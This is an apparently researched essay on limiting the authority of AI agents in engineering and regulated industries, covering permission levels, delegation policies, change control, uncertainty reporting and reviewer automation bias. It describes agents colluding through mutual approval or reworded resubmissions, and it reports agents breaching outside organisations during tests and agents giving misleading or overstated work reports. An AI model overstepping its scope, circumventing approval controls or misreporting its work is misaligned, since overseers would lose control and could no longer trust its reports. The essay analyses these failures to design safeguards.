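Suppose a company lets a design agent and a records agent approve each other's requests for access but not their own. The records agent approves the design agent's request for write access to the configuration record, and the design agent then approves the records agent's request for permission to release calculations. Both approvals appear in the log as complying with the rule against self-approval, because the requester and the approver are different agents. But the two agents can now do the calculations for a valve, release them and record the valve without involving a person. Together, they can obtain any permission that either is entitled to approve.

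Two agents that can approve each other's requests are effectively one party for access control. Adding a third does not help if A approves B's requests, B approves C's and C approves A's. Saltzer and Schroeder ask whether O'Hara could ever read a file. Answering that question for an agent means checking everything it could obtain through any sequence of approvals by other agents. Dykstra requires that when agents delegate to other agents, the chain of authority leads back to a human. The record must show what that person authorised, under what conditions, and how each step preserved accountability.

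Human colleagues can defeat separation of duties by colluding, but AI agents can defeat it without meaning to, because two copies of one model may find the same bad reason convincing. An agent can also repeat a request until it is approved. If the records agent wrongly approves 5% of improper requests, and each attempt is independent, a design agent that submits 20 differently worded versions of a request has a 64% chance of getting at least one approved (1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>). The company should limit the number of attempts and send repeated requests to a person.

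A second agent is much safer if it can refuse requests but can't grant them. It may then mistakenly block useful work or pass a bad request on to a person, but it can't give another agent new authority.

### Capability and permission

Even a very capable agent can have little authority. Zheng and colleagues, who work at ExxonMobil, rate the two separately on five-level scales.

| Level | Capability: what the agent can do | Permission: what the agent may do | Their label for the human role |
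|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recognise patterns and return results when called | Carry out single tasks when a person calls it | Hands on |
| 2 | Reason well enough to advise | Recommend, while people carry out every action | Instructions on |
| 3 | Plan and use tools to complete a defined task | Act under supervision, if each action has approval, is reversible or has a mitigation | Eyes on |
| 4 | Plan and complete open-ended work from a goal | Pursue a goal within fixed constraints, without approval of each step | Mind on |
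| 5 | Run, monitor and adapt a whole operation | Make decisions within policies that people set beforehand | Mind off |

Reviewers first assess the agent's capability, which sets the highest level of permission they can consider. They then ask whether the risk is acceptable and choose a lower level if it isn't. An application that is too risky even at level 1 needs a redesign. Reviewers rate a system of several agents as a whole, because agents that each reach level 3 may reach level 4 together.

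ExxonMobil gives its data-repair system less authority than the system's capability level would allow. The system finds gaps in drilling-sensor data, works out the cause and starts a job to fill them, which puts it at capability level 4. The company permits only level 3 because an unsupervised repair job could corrupt other data that depend on the result. A second system helps engineers who review about 20,000 oil-field reports a year. It has level 3 capability but only level 2 permission, so it can analyse and recommend while people make every consequential decision. Its conclusions are hard to verify independently, and installing wrongly sized equipment down a well is hard to undo.

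Zheng and colleagues say these cases demonstrate the framework's effectiveness, but they report no error rates or comparison with other ways of setting permission. Their case for the data-repair system also depends on its actions being reversible. A company can reverse a bad job only if it finds out in time, and they warn that such a job can reduce data quality without anyone noticing.

Limiting a system's permission by its capability also doesn't suit every machine. An airbag controller has almost no capability on this scale, yet it can safely act alone because people can test nearly everything it might do. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that a less capable system may deserve more freedom within a narrow scope, but their table allows a level 1 system only level 1 permission.

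### Putting the limits in writing

A single level of autonomy for a whole agent is too coarse when the agent can safely do some tasks alone and should never do others. *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* (Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma, 2026) proposes a written delegation policy that sets authority task by task. It argues that development teams currently bury these decisions in prompts, tool definitions and software settings.

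Before writing the policy, the team has to justify using an agent. It asks whether the steps are unpredictable, the information is unstructured and the work requires actions in several systems. It also asks whether people can check progress and limit harm, and it states in advance how much better than a simpler method the agent must be. In one example, an agent that coordinates hospital discharges has to reduce delays and medication-reconciliation errors by at least 20% over 90 patient episodes. A proposed code-review agent fails the test because its rules are explicit and an ordinary prompted model would be enough.

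An agent that passes gets a policy with three tiers of authority. The table shows Arora and colleagues' hospital example and the same tiers applied to the valve-sizing agent.

| Tier | Hospital discharge agent | Valve-sizing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous: may act without review | Read the patient's chart and compare medication lists | Read the approved inputs and run the qualified solver |
| Advisory: may propose, but a person must approve | Draft discharge instructions | Draft the calculation report and an entry for the record |
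| Prohibited: may never do, whatever its instructions | Sign discharge orders or change standing medication orders | Mark a report "verified", edit the record or change its own permissions |

The policy also covers combinations of tools, since two harmless permissions can be dangerous together. An agent that may both read patient files and send outside email could leak the files. The policy can forbid such a combination, or require a check by a person or a deterministic program before any action that changes another system. It also sets when the agent must stop, because an agent without a stopping rule has in effect been told to keep trying. For example, the hospital agent gives up control if chart data are still missing after two hours.

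Arora and colleagues developed the policy with advice from two senior practitioners and have not yet tested it on a real system. The prohibited tier would need to be enforced from outside the model. A hospital could give the agent no means of signing an order, so that the prohibition doesn't depend on the model following it.

Dykstra argues that accountable people should write such a policy, deciding in advance which actions need review and which they will never delegate, and should revisit those decisions as conditions change. In Dykstra's words, "The agent operates within the policy; it does not author it." Dykstra also wants an agent's authority to shrink as the evidence supporting it weakens. Reducing authority automatically is usually safer than extending it, but it also needs planning. A cyber-defence agent that gave up its powers during an attack, with no operator ready to take over,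 would leave the network undefended.

### What companies allow in practice

Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, interviewed eighteen senior practitioners in March and April 2026 about AI in software engineering. They sorted AI's authority into five levels, from help with local tasks to work across several organisations. No interviewee described their organisation as being at the top level.

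Several safety-critical organisations deliberately limited AI to completing code within components that people had defined. A software architect working on driver-assistance systems, where the target is no more than one failure in 100 million hours, said AI had little authority over the overall architecture, more over building individual components, and a growing role in restructuring modules. He said the field did not yet have the tools or methods to make an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough. His account suggests that missing safety evidence limits AI's authority more than lack of capability does.

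Other limits came from outside engineering. A bank required a human in the loop for every AI system, and the interviewee there accepted the delay in exchange for lower risk. An interviewee in defence surveillance said national law made humans responsible for lethal decisions. He considered the law a tighter constraint than the technology and expected the law to change quickly in a war.

A national digital-services agency combined loose policy with strict enforcement. About 94% of its development staff used generative AI daily while the rules were still being written, but it masked personal data so that they never reached the model. At a company that modernises old software, AI agents had wide authority even though the interviewee said he did not trust AI at all. He relied on validation by people and other checks.

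Bosch and colleagues propose that danger arises when an AI system's authority exceeds the organisation's assurance, data controls, containment and human oversight, and that more protection than the authority requires creates unnecessary friction. They present this as a hypothesis for others to test. They chose interviewees for variety and did not compare accident rates, so the study can't establish whether the more restrictive companies were safer.

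### Changes approved in advance

People can also extend a system's authority carelessly. One interviewee, a consultant on autonomous underwater vehicles, described engineers who gave a $5 million vehicle more autonomy without first repeating its controlled tests. In a later trial, the vehicle went off course after the third obstacle, and its kill switch stopped it.

A system that keeps learning can change its behaviour without anyone deciding that it should. Some regulators let the maker describe future changes in the original application, since requiring a new approval for each one would discourage improvements, including safety improvements.

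The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does this for medical devices with AI functions through a predetermined change control plan. The current guidance, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), dates from August 2025 and follows a version that the Federal Register (2024) announced in December 2024. It recommends that a plan have three parts:

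- **Description of modifications.** The manufacturer states which changes it intends to make.
- **Modification protocol.** The manufacturer explains how it will develop, validate and introduce each change. According to Mondaq, which summarised the December 2024 version, the protocol has to address data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures.
- **Impact assessment.** The manufacturer sets out the benefits and risks of the changes and their effects on the AI function and the device as a whole.

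The FDA reviews the plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes described in the plan without a new submission for each one. Suppose a program looks for bleeding in brain scans, and its plan allows retraining on images from a new make of scanner. The protocol might require the retrained version to find at least as many bleeds as the old one in a set of scans not used for training. The plan would not let the manufacturer use the program to look for tumours.

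The EU's AI Act similarly requires a new conformity assessment when a high-risk AI system is substantially modified. A substantial modification is a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. If a system continues to learn after it goes on sale, changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation do not count. A customer who substantially modifies a high-risk system can become responsible for the provider's legal duties.

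These rules do not yet bind most providers. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Under the EU Machinery Regulation, due to apply from 20 January 2027, control systems with self-evolving behaviour must not make a machine act beyond its "defined task and movement space". The manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. A warehouse robot could therefore learn a faster route within its marked area, but not one that crosses the public walkway beside it.

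The machinery rule is easier to enforce from outside, because a separate sensor can stop the robot at the boundary regardless of what it has learned. A program that reads brain scans has no such boundary. A retrained version may miss more bleeds while still doing only its assigned task, so regulators also need to control how the manufacturer retrains and tests it.

### Changes a nuclear plant may approve itself

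US nuclear regulation has long let a licensed plant approve some of its own changes. The text in force in July 2026, eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, is section 50.59 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations. It lets a licensee change the plant or procedures described in its safety analysis report without a licence amendment, provided the change does not alter the technical specifications in the licence or meet any of eight criteria. The licensee needs an amendment if the change would:

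1. more than minimally increase the frequency of an accident already analysed
2. more than minimally increase the likelihood that equipment important to safety will malfunction
3. more than minimally increase the consequences of an accident already analysed
4. more than minimally increase the consequences of such a malfunction
5. create the possibility of a new type of accident
6. create the possibility of a malfunction with a new result
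7. exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that contains radioactive material
8. depart from an evaluation method that the safety report describes

Suppose a plant's operator wants to replace a relief valve with a larger one. The new valve would release pressure faster, but it would also release more fluid if it stuck open, so the engineers have to consider the fourth criterion. If the increase in consequences is minimal and no other criterion applies, the operator may go ahead. It must keep a written evaluation explaining why it didn't need an amendment, and send the regulator a summary at least every 24 months.

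The eighth criterion prevents a licensee from making a change look acceptable by choosing a more favourable calculation. The licensee may alter an element of the method only if the results are conservative or essentially the same, and may switch to another method only if the regulator has approved that method for the intended use. The licensee therefore approves the change itself, but someone else controls most of the standard it applies.

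This is a useful but limited precedent for giving an AI system some authority over its own changes. Someone has to judge whether an increase is "more than minimal", and the plant's operator has an interest in deciding that it isn't. But unlike an agent, the operator has a licence to lose and named people who answer for the evaluation. An agent could also make thousands of changes in the 24 months between reports. Any criteria for an agent would need to be precise enough for a separate program to check before each change takes effect.

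The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) may soon give licensees more freedom. It proposed a broad revision of its licensing rules on 1 July 2026. According to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026), plants could use numerical risk results to show that an increase is no more than minimal. They could also change some evaluation methods that now need NRC review, if they adopted an acceptable programme for verification, validation and uncertainty. Licensees would then have more control over the standard for judging changes as well as the changes themselves, and the programme would have to provide much of the protection that NRC review provides now. According to the NRC, the executive order behind the revision requires final rules within 18 months of 23 May 2025, or by late November 2026.

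### Agents that exceeded their scope in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out (*OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, 2026). METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, so a plan that relied on their separation would have failed. OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026).

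On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured evaluations (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). The earliest case was in April. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. The misconfiguration shows that outside enforcement can fail through human error, so the people who set up a permission control need to test it before relying on it.

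Both cases arose in tests of hacking skill, so they are poor evidence of how often an agent would exceed its authority in ordinary engineering work. OpenAI later shelved the general release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). A company that uses agents can look for the same problem by counting the requests that its permission controls refuse.

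## Stating uncertainty instead of hiding it

A company can count the requests that its permission controls refuse, but not the things an agent leaves out of a report. An approver depends on that report to know what she is approving. If nobody tells the engineer that the valve's fluid data were out of range, she will think the calculation she is approving used valid data. The rule that requires separate approval should therefore also require disclosure.

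The harm can spread when the reader is another agent. Coding agents now take on tasks that last several sessions, and an agent that resumes the work in a fresh context depends on records from earlier sessions. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes how a false claim in those records gives false assurance. The recipient may accept incomplete work without checking it, and the mistake can carry over into later steps or another agent's work.

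Doubt can be missing from a result for different reasons:

- The system has no means of estimating its uncertainty.
- The system estimates its uncertainty badly.
- The system has grounds for doubt but leaves them out or misstates them.

When an AI system's statement of uncertainty is missing or wrong, the remedy depends on the reason. If no estimate is possible, people have to limit the harm from outside the system. If the estimate is bad, they need to compare the system's estimates with known answers. If the system left the uncertainty out, they need a record that the system doesn't write itself.

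### When nobody can supply a number

Nuclear engineers combine the failure probabilities of pumps, valves and sensors to estimate how often a reactor might suffer an accident. But in *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), the nuclear regulators of Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States wrote that "no method exists" to quantify the failure probability of an AI component within a system. They suggest relying on the surrounding design instead, for example by having conventional components restrict what the AI can output. They state in a disclaimer that the paper is neither a set of requirements nor guidance.

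The statement still stands. The NRC's web page on its international work, last reviewed on 5 November 2026, presents the paper as a source of guiding principles and mentions no replacement. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a consultant's report for the UK regulator, reaches a similar view. A trained model's failures are systematic in principle, since the same input produces the same failure, but nobody can say in advance which inputs those are. Engineers therefore have to treat the failures as random, without good techniques for modelling them. Testing helps less than usual because a model's output can change abruptly between two similar inputs, so passing a test on both is weak evidence about the inputs in between.

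But the regulators' sentence is too strong if taken literally. Tan's sample sizes show that a company can establish an upper limit on the error rate of a frozen model, provided the test cases come from the same population as the real ones. There is no method yet for extending that limit to a plant where sensors age and conditions change.

Valiaveedu (2026), in *Operability and Functionality within Advanced Cyber Systems*, proposes a partial answer for neural networks that don't change in use. Engineers would divide the inputs into bands, such as temperature ranges, and run many tests in each. They would then describe each band's failure rate with a beta distribution, a curve over the possible rates that narrows as results accumulate.

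Suppose a network fails twice in 1,000 tests between 70 and 72 degrees, and never in 20 tests above 75. If every failure rate was equally plausible before testing, there is a 95% chance that the rate in the cooler band is below about 0.6%. For the hotter band, the same calculation gives a 95% chance that the rate is below about 13%, a much looser bound because there were so few tests. Engineers can use this method to see where they know little, but it depends on the tests resembling conditions in the plant.

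Some models, such as Gaussian processes, give a margin of uncertainty with every prediction, and the margin grows where data are thin. Nuclear Engineering International describes how digiLab, a British company, uses Gaussian processes in fusion research, though the account comes largely from digiLab itself. A language model can also attach a confidence percentage to its answer when asked, but the percentage is meaningful only if the model is well calibrated.

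### Calibration and a batch of welds

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the observed frequency of being right. Suppose a model inspects X-ray images and calls 1,000 welds sound, each with 99% confidence. A more thorough inspection later finds that only 970 are sound, so the model was wrong about 30 welds when its stated confidence implied about 10. Chance is a poor explanation, because a model that was right 99% of the time would almost never make more than 20 mistakes in 1,000 welds.

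The difference matters when deciding how many welds to reinspect. If defects occur independently, 99% confidence in each weld implies a 39% chance that a vessel with 50 of these welds has at least one defective weld. At the true rate of 97%, the chance is 78%.

A well-calibrated model can still be useless. If 3% of a factory's welds are defective, a program that reports "97% likely to be sound" for every weld without inspecting any is perfectly calibrated but never identifies a bad one. Confidence also has to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. A common measure of this is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

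Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) tested this on unsolved mathematics in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* They asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to choose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of proving or disproving, and to state a probability for each. An audit removed 13, and the model attempted the other 87. Its probabilities predicted which problems it could solve better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.714.

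That AUROC does not measure whether the probabilities were the right size, since it would be the same if the model had halved every one of them. The way the model chose the problems also makes overconfidence more likely, because a model that picks the tasks it predicts it can do will tend to pick those whose difficulty it has underestimated. The same would happen if an engineering agent decided which calculations it could do unsupervised.

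*ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 private multiple-choice questions and asked them to state their confidence. It used the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several models did worse than a baseline of calibrated random guessing despite reasonable accuracy. Greater scale and more reasoning effort generally helped, but newer models were not always better. Two models beat the human tester.

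A fairly accurate model can get a worse Brier score than a random guesser if it overstates its confidence. On questions with four options, someone who guesses at random and correctly reports 25% confidence has an average Brier score of about 0.188, where lower is better. A model that is right 80% of the time but always reports 99% confidence scores 0.196.

The Brier score can also hide the kind of error that matters most in safety work. The weld model understated the number of bad welds by a factor of three, yet stating 97% instead of 99% would have improved its score only from 0.0295 to 0.0291. A company should therefore also count the errors among results that the model called nearly certain, because a good average score on quiz questions is weak evidence about those errors.

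### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a model's unreliable confidence into a statement with a mathematical guarantee by letting the model give more than one answer. For the weld model, with a target of 99%, it works as follows.

1. Engineers set aside 999 welds whose true condition they know and that played no part in training the model.
2. They score each weld by how badly the model did on it. A simple score is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct label, "sound" or "defective".
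3. They sort the scores and take the 990th smallest as the threshold. In general, with *n* cases and a permitted error rate α, it is the (*n* + 1)(1 − α)th smallest, rounded up.
4. For a new weld, the system reports every label whose score is no higher than the threshold.

Suppose the threshold is 0.93, so the system keeps any label the model gives a probability of at least 7%. If the model gives a new weld 96% for "sound" and 4% for "defective", the system reports "sound". If the model gives 90% and 10%, the system reports both labels, which amounts to "undecided", and an inspector has to check the weld.

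The reported set is guaranteed to contain the true label at least 99% of the time. This holds because the new weld's score is equally likely to fall anywhere when ranked with the scores of the 999 known welds, so it has a 1% chance of being among the ten highest. The model doesn't have to be calibrated. If it is overconfident, some of the known welds will have very high scores, the threshold will rise and the system will report "undecided" more often.

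The argument holds only if the new welds are exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that nothing systematic distinguishes them. This would fail in an example from the three nuclear regulators, where a company moves a weld-inspection model to a different type of metal weld in a different environment. The old scores would no longer describe how the model behaves, but the system would keep issuing results in the same format, with nothing in them to show that the guarantee no longer held.

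Even when conditions stay the same, the 99% guarantee applies to the average across all welds, and the error rate for a rare kind may be much higher. Suppose 30 of the next 1,000 welds are defective. The guarantee allows about ten errors, and all ten could be defective welds that the system reports as sound. The system would then miss a third of the defects and still meet the guarantee.

Engineers can deal with this by calculating a separate threshold from defective welds alone. But a 99% guarantee needs at least 99 known defective welds. With fewer, the method can never rule out "defective", so it never clears a weld. This is inconvenient, but it accurately reflects the evidence. The same minimum applies to each unusual material or joint that needs its own guarantee.

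The 99% covers all 1,000 welds, including those the system reports as undecided, so a reader can also mistake it for the accuracy of the definite answers. If 200 welds are undecided, the system can't be wrong about those, because both labels are in the set. Ten errors among the other 800 would be an error rate of 1.25% for the definite answers.

Conformal prediction suits a question that is asked thousands of times and whose answers eventually become known. It helps little with a single valve report that makes twenty different claims, where the reader depends on the report being complete and true.

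### What agents leave out of their reports

An agent that reviews documents can easily have reason to doubt its review, because its own record shows which documents it opened. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) gave agents review tasks with required files and planted defects. In 67.9% of runs, the agent left at least one required file entirely unread.

Depending on the model, 59% to 96% of those incomplete runs ended in a misleading report. Some reports claimed a complete review, contradicting the agent's own context, and others didn't mention the gap. Even at the lowest of those rates for every model, at least 40% of all runs ended in a misleading report. Agents also missed planted defects more often when they overclaimed than when they had opened all the files, so the reader would have been wrong about the result as well as the procedure.

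This result holds whether or not the agents meant to deceive anyone, because they had the information in their context and didn't pass it on to the reader. The problem is also among the easiest to fix, since the computer that stores the files can log which ones the agent opened. The log wouldn't prove that the agent reviewed a file properly, but it would have exposed the gap in every one of those runs.

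Other false claims are harder to catch with a log. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* sorts 339 of them into four categories: misreported observations, misattributed evidence, overstated success and faulty technical explanations. These are collected examples and don't show how often agents make such claims. One possible cause, according to the paper, is that training rewards correct code and signs of completion, while faithful reporting is harder to measure. A second model may not correct for this, because model judges can take confident closing language as a sign that the work is finished.

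An honest report sometimes has to decline to give a result. Researchers call this abstention, and *AbstentionBench* (2025) counts an answer as an abstention if it admits ignorance, expresses strong uncertainty or points out what is wrong with the question. *PhantomBench* (2026) reports that the main finding of *AbstentionBench* was that fine-tuning models for reasoning made them worse at abstaining. This can be consistent with the finding that more reasoning effort improves calibration, because the tasks differ. The calibration finding comes from multiple-choice tests, where every question has a right answer among the options, whereas abstention requires noticing that there may be none. The *AbstentionBench* result dates from 2025, so current models may behave differently.

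*PhantomBench* tests models with questions about things that don't exist, and presents evidence that their behaviour on these questions predicts how they handle questions about real but rare things. A company could likewise ask its valve-sizing agent for the properties of an invented fluid. If the agent supplies them, the company has reason to doubt the agent's figures for uncommon real fluids.

Models can also abstain for no good reason. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) collected questions on which models had chosen "Unknown", then removed that option and asked again. The models were right about 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When asked why they had abstained, the models called the question unanswerable in 94.6% to 100% of cases.

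In safety work, it is often sensible for an AI agent to decline a question it has a one-in-three chance of getting wrong. It is more troubling if the agent falsely says the question has no answer, because an engineer who believes this will look for missing data when they only needed a better source. Someone therefore needs to check the agent's stated reason for doubt as well.

### What regulators ask for

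The three nuclear regulators suggest that AI systems "may" need new features to indicate uncertainty, and alarms for questionable performance. A draft for the drug industry, *Annex 22*, is much more specific. PIC/S, an international group of medicines inspectorates, and the EU are both developing it. It covers AI in good manufacturing practice (GMP), the rules for making medicines, and applies to models used in critical tasks, such as accepting or rejecting a product.

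During testing, the system should log the model's confidence score for each classification where applicable. The model should have a suitable threshold, and the manufacturer should consider having it report "undecided" when confidence is very low. Under other clauses that address the weaknesses of averages, manufacturers should divide the inputs into subgroups where applicable, for example by type and severity of defect, and test enough cases in each for statistical confidence. Once the model is in use, they should regularly check whether the inputs have drifted from those it was tested for.

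Under the draft, however, manufacturers would record confidence scores and set a threshold but would not have to show that the scores are calibrated. The weld model's scores would pass a 95% threshold on all 1,000 welds, including the 30 bad ones. A careful manufacturer would compare the logged scores with the true results, and the final text could easily require this comparison.

The annex is not yet in force. The European Medicines Agency's *Final Minutes* (2026), from a June meeting, give early 2027 as the planned publication date. Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* (2026) still called it a draft on 17 November.

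The draft's scope may also change. It currently excludes large language models from critical uses, along with any model that can give different outputs for identical inputs. After a 2025 consultation showed support for allowing them, EMA held a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026 to gather evidence on possible safeguards. EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* page for the event lists the questions put to experts, including how to ensure timely escalation when a safeguard fails or detects uncertainty. That question would become pressing if EMA allowed language models, because their stated confidence is harder to interpret than a classifier's score.

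The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to state in the instructions for use the system's accuracy and how they measured it, its limitations, and known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect its performance. Buyers can learn from this how the system performed in testing. But this requirement doesn't call for a warning with each result, so a hospital could receive an accurate manual and still have no sign that a particular scan is unlike anything in the test data.

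These are among the high-risk duties postponed to December 2027 or later. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus* (2026) reports that the provisional deal of May 2026 exempts machinery from direct application of the Act and lets the European Commission add AI requirements under the Machinery Regulation instead. A factory robot maker's duty to state accuracy will therefore depend on what the Commission adds.

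### A report that shows its gaps

A usable report marks each claim as verified, violated or not verified, and lists the evidence and assumptions behind it. Sion and April's assurance reports for software follow a similar principle. For the relief valve, the report might look like this before anyone corrects the fluid data.

| Claim | Status | Evidence or reason | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| The opening follows from the specified formula and inputs | Verified | The qualified solver also returned 780 mm² | The gas leaves the valve at the speed of sound |
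| The fluid data cover the valve's temperature and pressure | Violated | An automatic range check failed | The recorded range is correct |
| The selected valve is large enough | Not verified | The required opening depends on the fluid data | None yet |
| A blocked outlet is the worst event for the vessel | Not verified | Nobody has analysed a fire beneath it | None yet |

In its original report, the agent wrote only "verified" for what this report separates into four rows. The word was accurate only for the first row, and only if the assumption beside that row is true.

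The list of claims should come from the approved specification, and every claim should start as "not verified". Only evidence from outside the agent, such as a solver's output or an inspector's record, should change a claim's status. If the agent skips a step, the claim stays "not verified" and the reader can see the gap. If the agent wrote the list itself, it could leave out that claim, and the report would still look complete.

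The table covers only the questions someone thought to put in the specification, such as the one about the worst event. An approver should still ask what is missing, and a short table leaves more time for that than a long report in confident prose.

### When warnings become noise

Engineers may object that people soon stop reading warnings, and this is largely true. A notice on every page that AI can make mistakes doesn't help readers tell which pages are doubtful, and mainly lets the supplier say later that it warned everyone.

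More specific warnings can also fail if there are too many. Suppose 30 welds in 1,000 are defective, and a cautious system flags 300 welds, including 27 of the defective ones. More than nine in ten flags are false alarms, and an inspector may reasonably begin to hurry. With a stricter threshold, the system might flag 60 welds, including 24 of the defective ones. The inspector can now take each flag seriously, but the system misses six defective welds instead of three.

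The right threshold for a plant depends on what a bad weld would do and how many welds the inspectors can examine properly. An accountable person should choose it, because a system allowed to set its own threshold could pick one that hides its uncertainty.

It also helps if uncertainty automatically changes the next step, rather than only producing a message that someone has to read. The record can be set up so that an undecided weld can't be listed as sound until an inspector enters a result. The solver's range check stops the valve calculation in the same way. These stops slow the work, and people under pressure may learn to clear them without looking. This is a form of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking.

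If inspectors record what they find, a company can check whether the system's warnings are worth the inspectors' time. It can compare the defect rate among welds the system flagged as uncertain with the rate in a random sample of welds the system passed. If the two rates are about the same, the inspectors would do as well choosing welds at random.

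## The person who approves, and the case of nuclear licensing

An inspector who clears a warning without looking has still approved the weld. The record will show a name and a date, but not whether the inspector studied the X-ray or only read the word "sound" beside it. Requiring a person's signature formally stops an AI system from approving its own work, but the system may still decide the outcome in practice if that person tends to agree with whatever it reports.

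### What people do with a machine's answer

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. A person makes an error of omission by missing a problem that the machine didn't report, and an error of commission by following the machine's wrong advice when other evidence contradicts it. An engineer reviewing the relief valve might assume the fluid data are sound because the report contains no warning about them. Or she might calculate an opening of 872 mm², see 780 mm² in the report and conclude that she had made a mistake.

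Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, reviewed experiments on this bias and on complacency, in which people monitor a reliable machine too little. They explain both in terms of attention. Both occur when several tasks compete for it, and both affect experts as well as novices. Simple practice or training doesn't eliminate either.

People can catch a smaller share of a machine's errors when the machine is more reliable. According to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, people in one experiment caught more of a machine's failures when it was less reliable, though still fewer than people who did the task by hand. Suppose a model errs in 10% of its reports and the reviewer catches 70% of the errors, so that 3% of the reports go out wrong. A better model errs in only 1%, but the reviewer, who now rarely finds an error, catches only 30% of them.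 The share that goes out wrong falls to 0.7%, but a company that assumed the reviewer still caught 70% would expect 0.3%.

Medicine has the most controlled studies of people reviewing automated advice. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026) collects them for nuclear safety analysts.

| Who decided, and how | Advice they received | Effect on their decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians in 13 US states, in a randomised trial with written cases | Accurate AI | Accuracy rose by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points |
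| Clinicians in the same trial | Systematically biased AI | Accuracy fell by 11.3 points, or by 9.1 with explanations |
| Hospital residents reading heart traces | Deliberately wrong computer readings | Accuracy fell from 57% to 48% |
| Clinicians in several studies of decision aids | Automated guidance | They changed a right answer to a wrong one in 6% to 11% of cases |
| Physicians assessing chest pain, in a 2025 trial | GPT-4 | Accuracy rose from 47% to 65% for one patient group and from 63% to 80% for another |

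Going by the randomised trial's results, flawed advice in one case out of five would roughly cancel the benefit of accurate advice in the other four. A model that errs much less often would still help on average. But approval matters most when the model is wrong, and in those cases the clinicians did worse than they would have alone. Explanations of the AI's reasoning didn't protect them, since the difference between 11.3 and 9.1 points could easily be due to chance.

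People are also bad at predicting their own behaviour. Stein describes pilots who had said they would not shut down an engine in response to a false automated alert, and then did so in a cockpit simulator. A reviewer's sincere promise to check everything is therefore weak evidence that they will.

Stein acknowledges that there is little direct evidence from nuclear review, where AI is still new. A licence reviewer has months to decide, so haste is less of a problem than in a cockpit. But over months or years, reviewers can get used to a system that is nearly always right, lose the skill of working without it, or assume that a colleague has checked. Stein cites an experiment in which teams did no better than individuals at noticing irregularities that the automation failed to flag.

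### Judging before reading

A human reviewer's great advantage over a second AI model is that she learned engineering in a different way, so she is likely to make different mistakes. She loses part of this advantage if she reads the model's answer first, because the answer influences what she looks for and her judgement is no longer independent.

Suppose the valve report names a blocked outlet as the worst event for the vessel, then gives two pages of tidy arithmetic. The engineer will probably check the arithmetic. If she had only been given a drawing of the vessel and asked to list whatever could overpressure it, she might have listed a fire. In the covariance model of shared errors, reading the report first makes her more likely to miss an error on the inputs that the AI got wrong.

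Stein recommends that a qualified reviewer form an initial assessment of any safety-significant conclusion before seeing what the AI concluded. This can use up much of the time the AI saved, so Stein would not require it for everything. The assessment can be brief. For the valve, the engineer could write down the worst event, the range over which the fluid data are valid and a rough size for the opening, then compare these with the report.

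Stein also recommends planting errors without telling the reviewers which documents contain them, then counting how many they find. This measures the reviewer instead of the AI. A useful estimate requires a fair number of planted errors. A reviewer who misses 8 out of 20 has an apparent miss rate of 40%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 64%. The planted errors also need to resemble the model's own, and someone has to keep a list of them and remove every one before the documents go into use.

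Planted errors may also keep reviewers alert, because people look harder when they expect to find something. Some evidence from aviation supports this. Stein reports that exposing pilots to deliberate automation failures during training reduces automation bias more than just warning them that the automation can fail, but doesn't eliminate it.

Reviewers also need to do some of the work without AI so they can still recognise a bad result. *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development* describes earlier research in which automation led people to cross-check information less often, and raises the possibility that they lose skill without noticing. Stein would schedule some reviews without AI and keep the older tools and procedures available for them.

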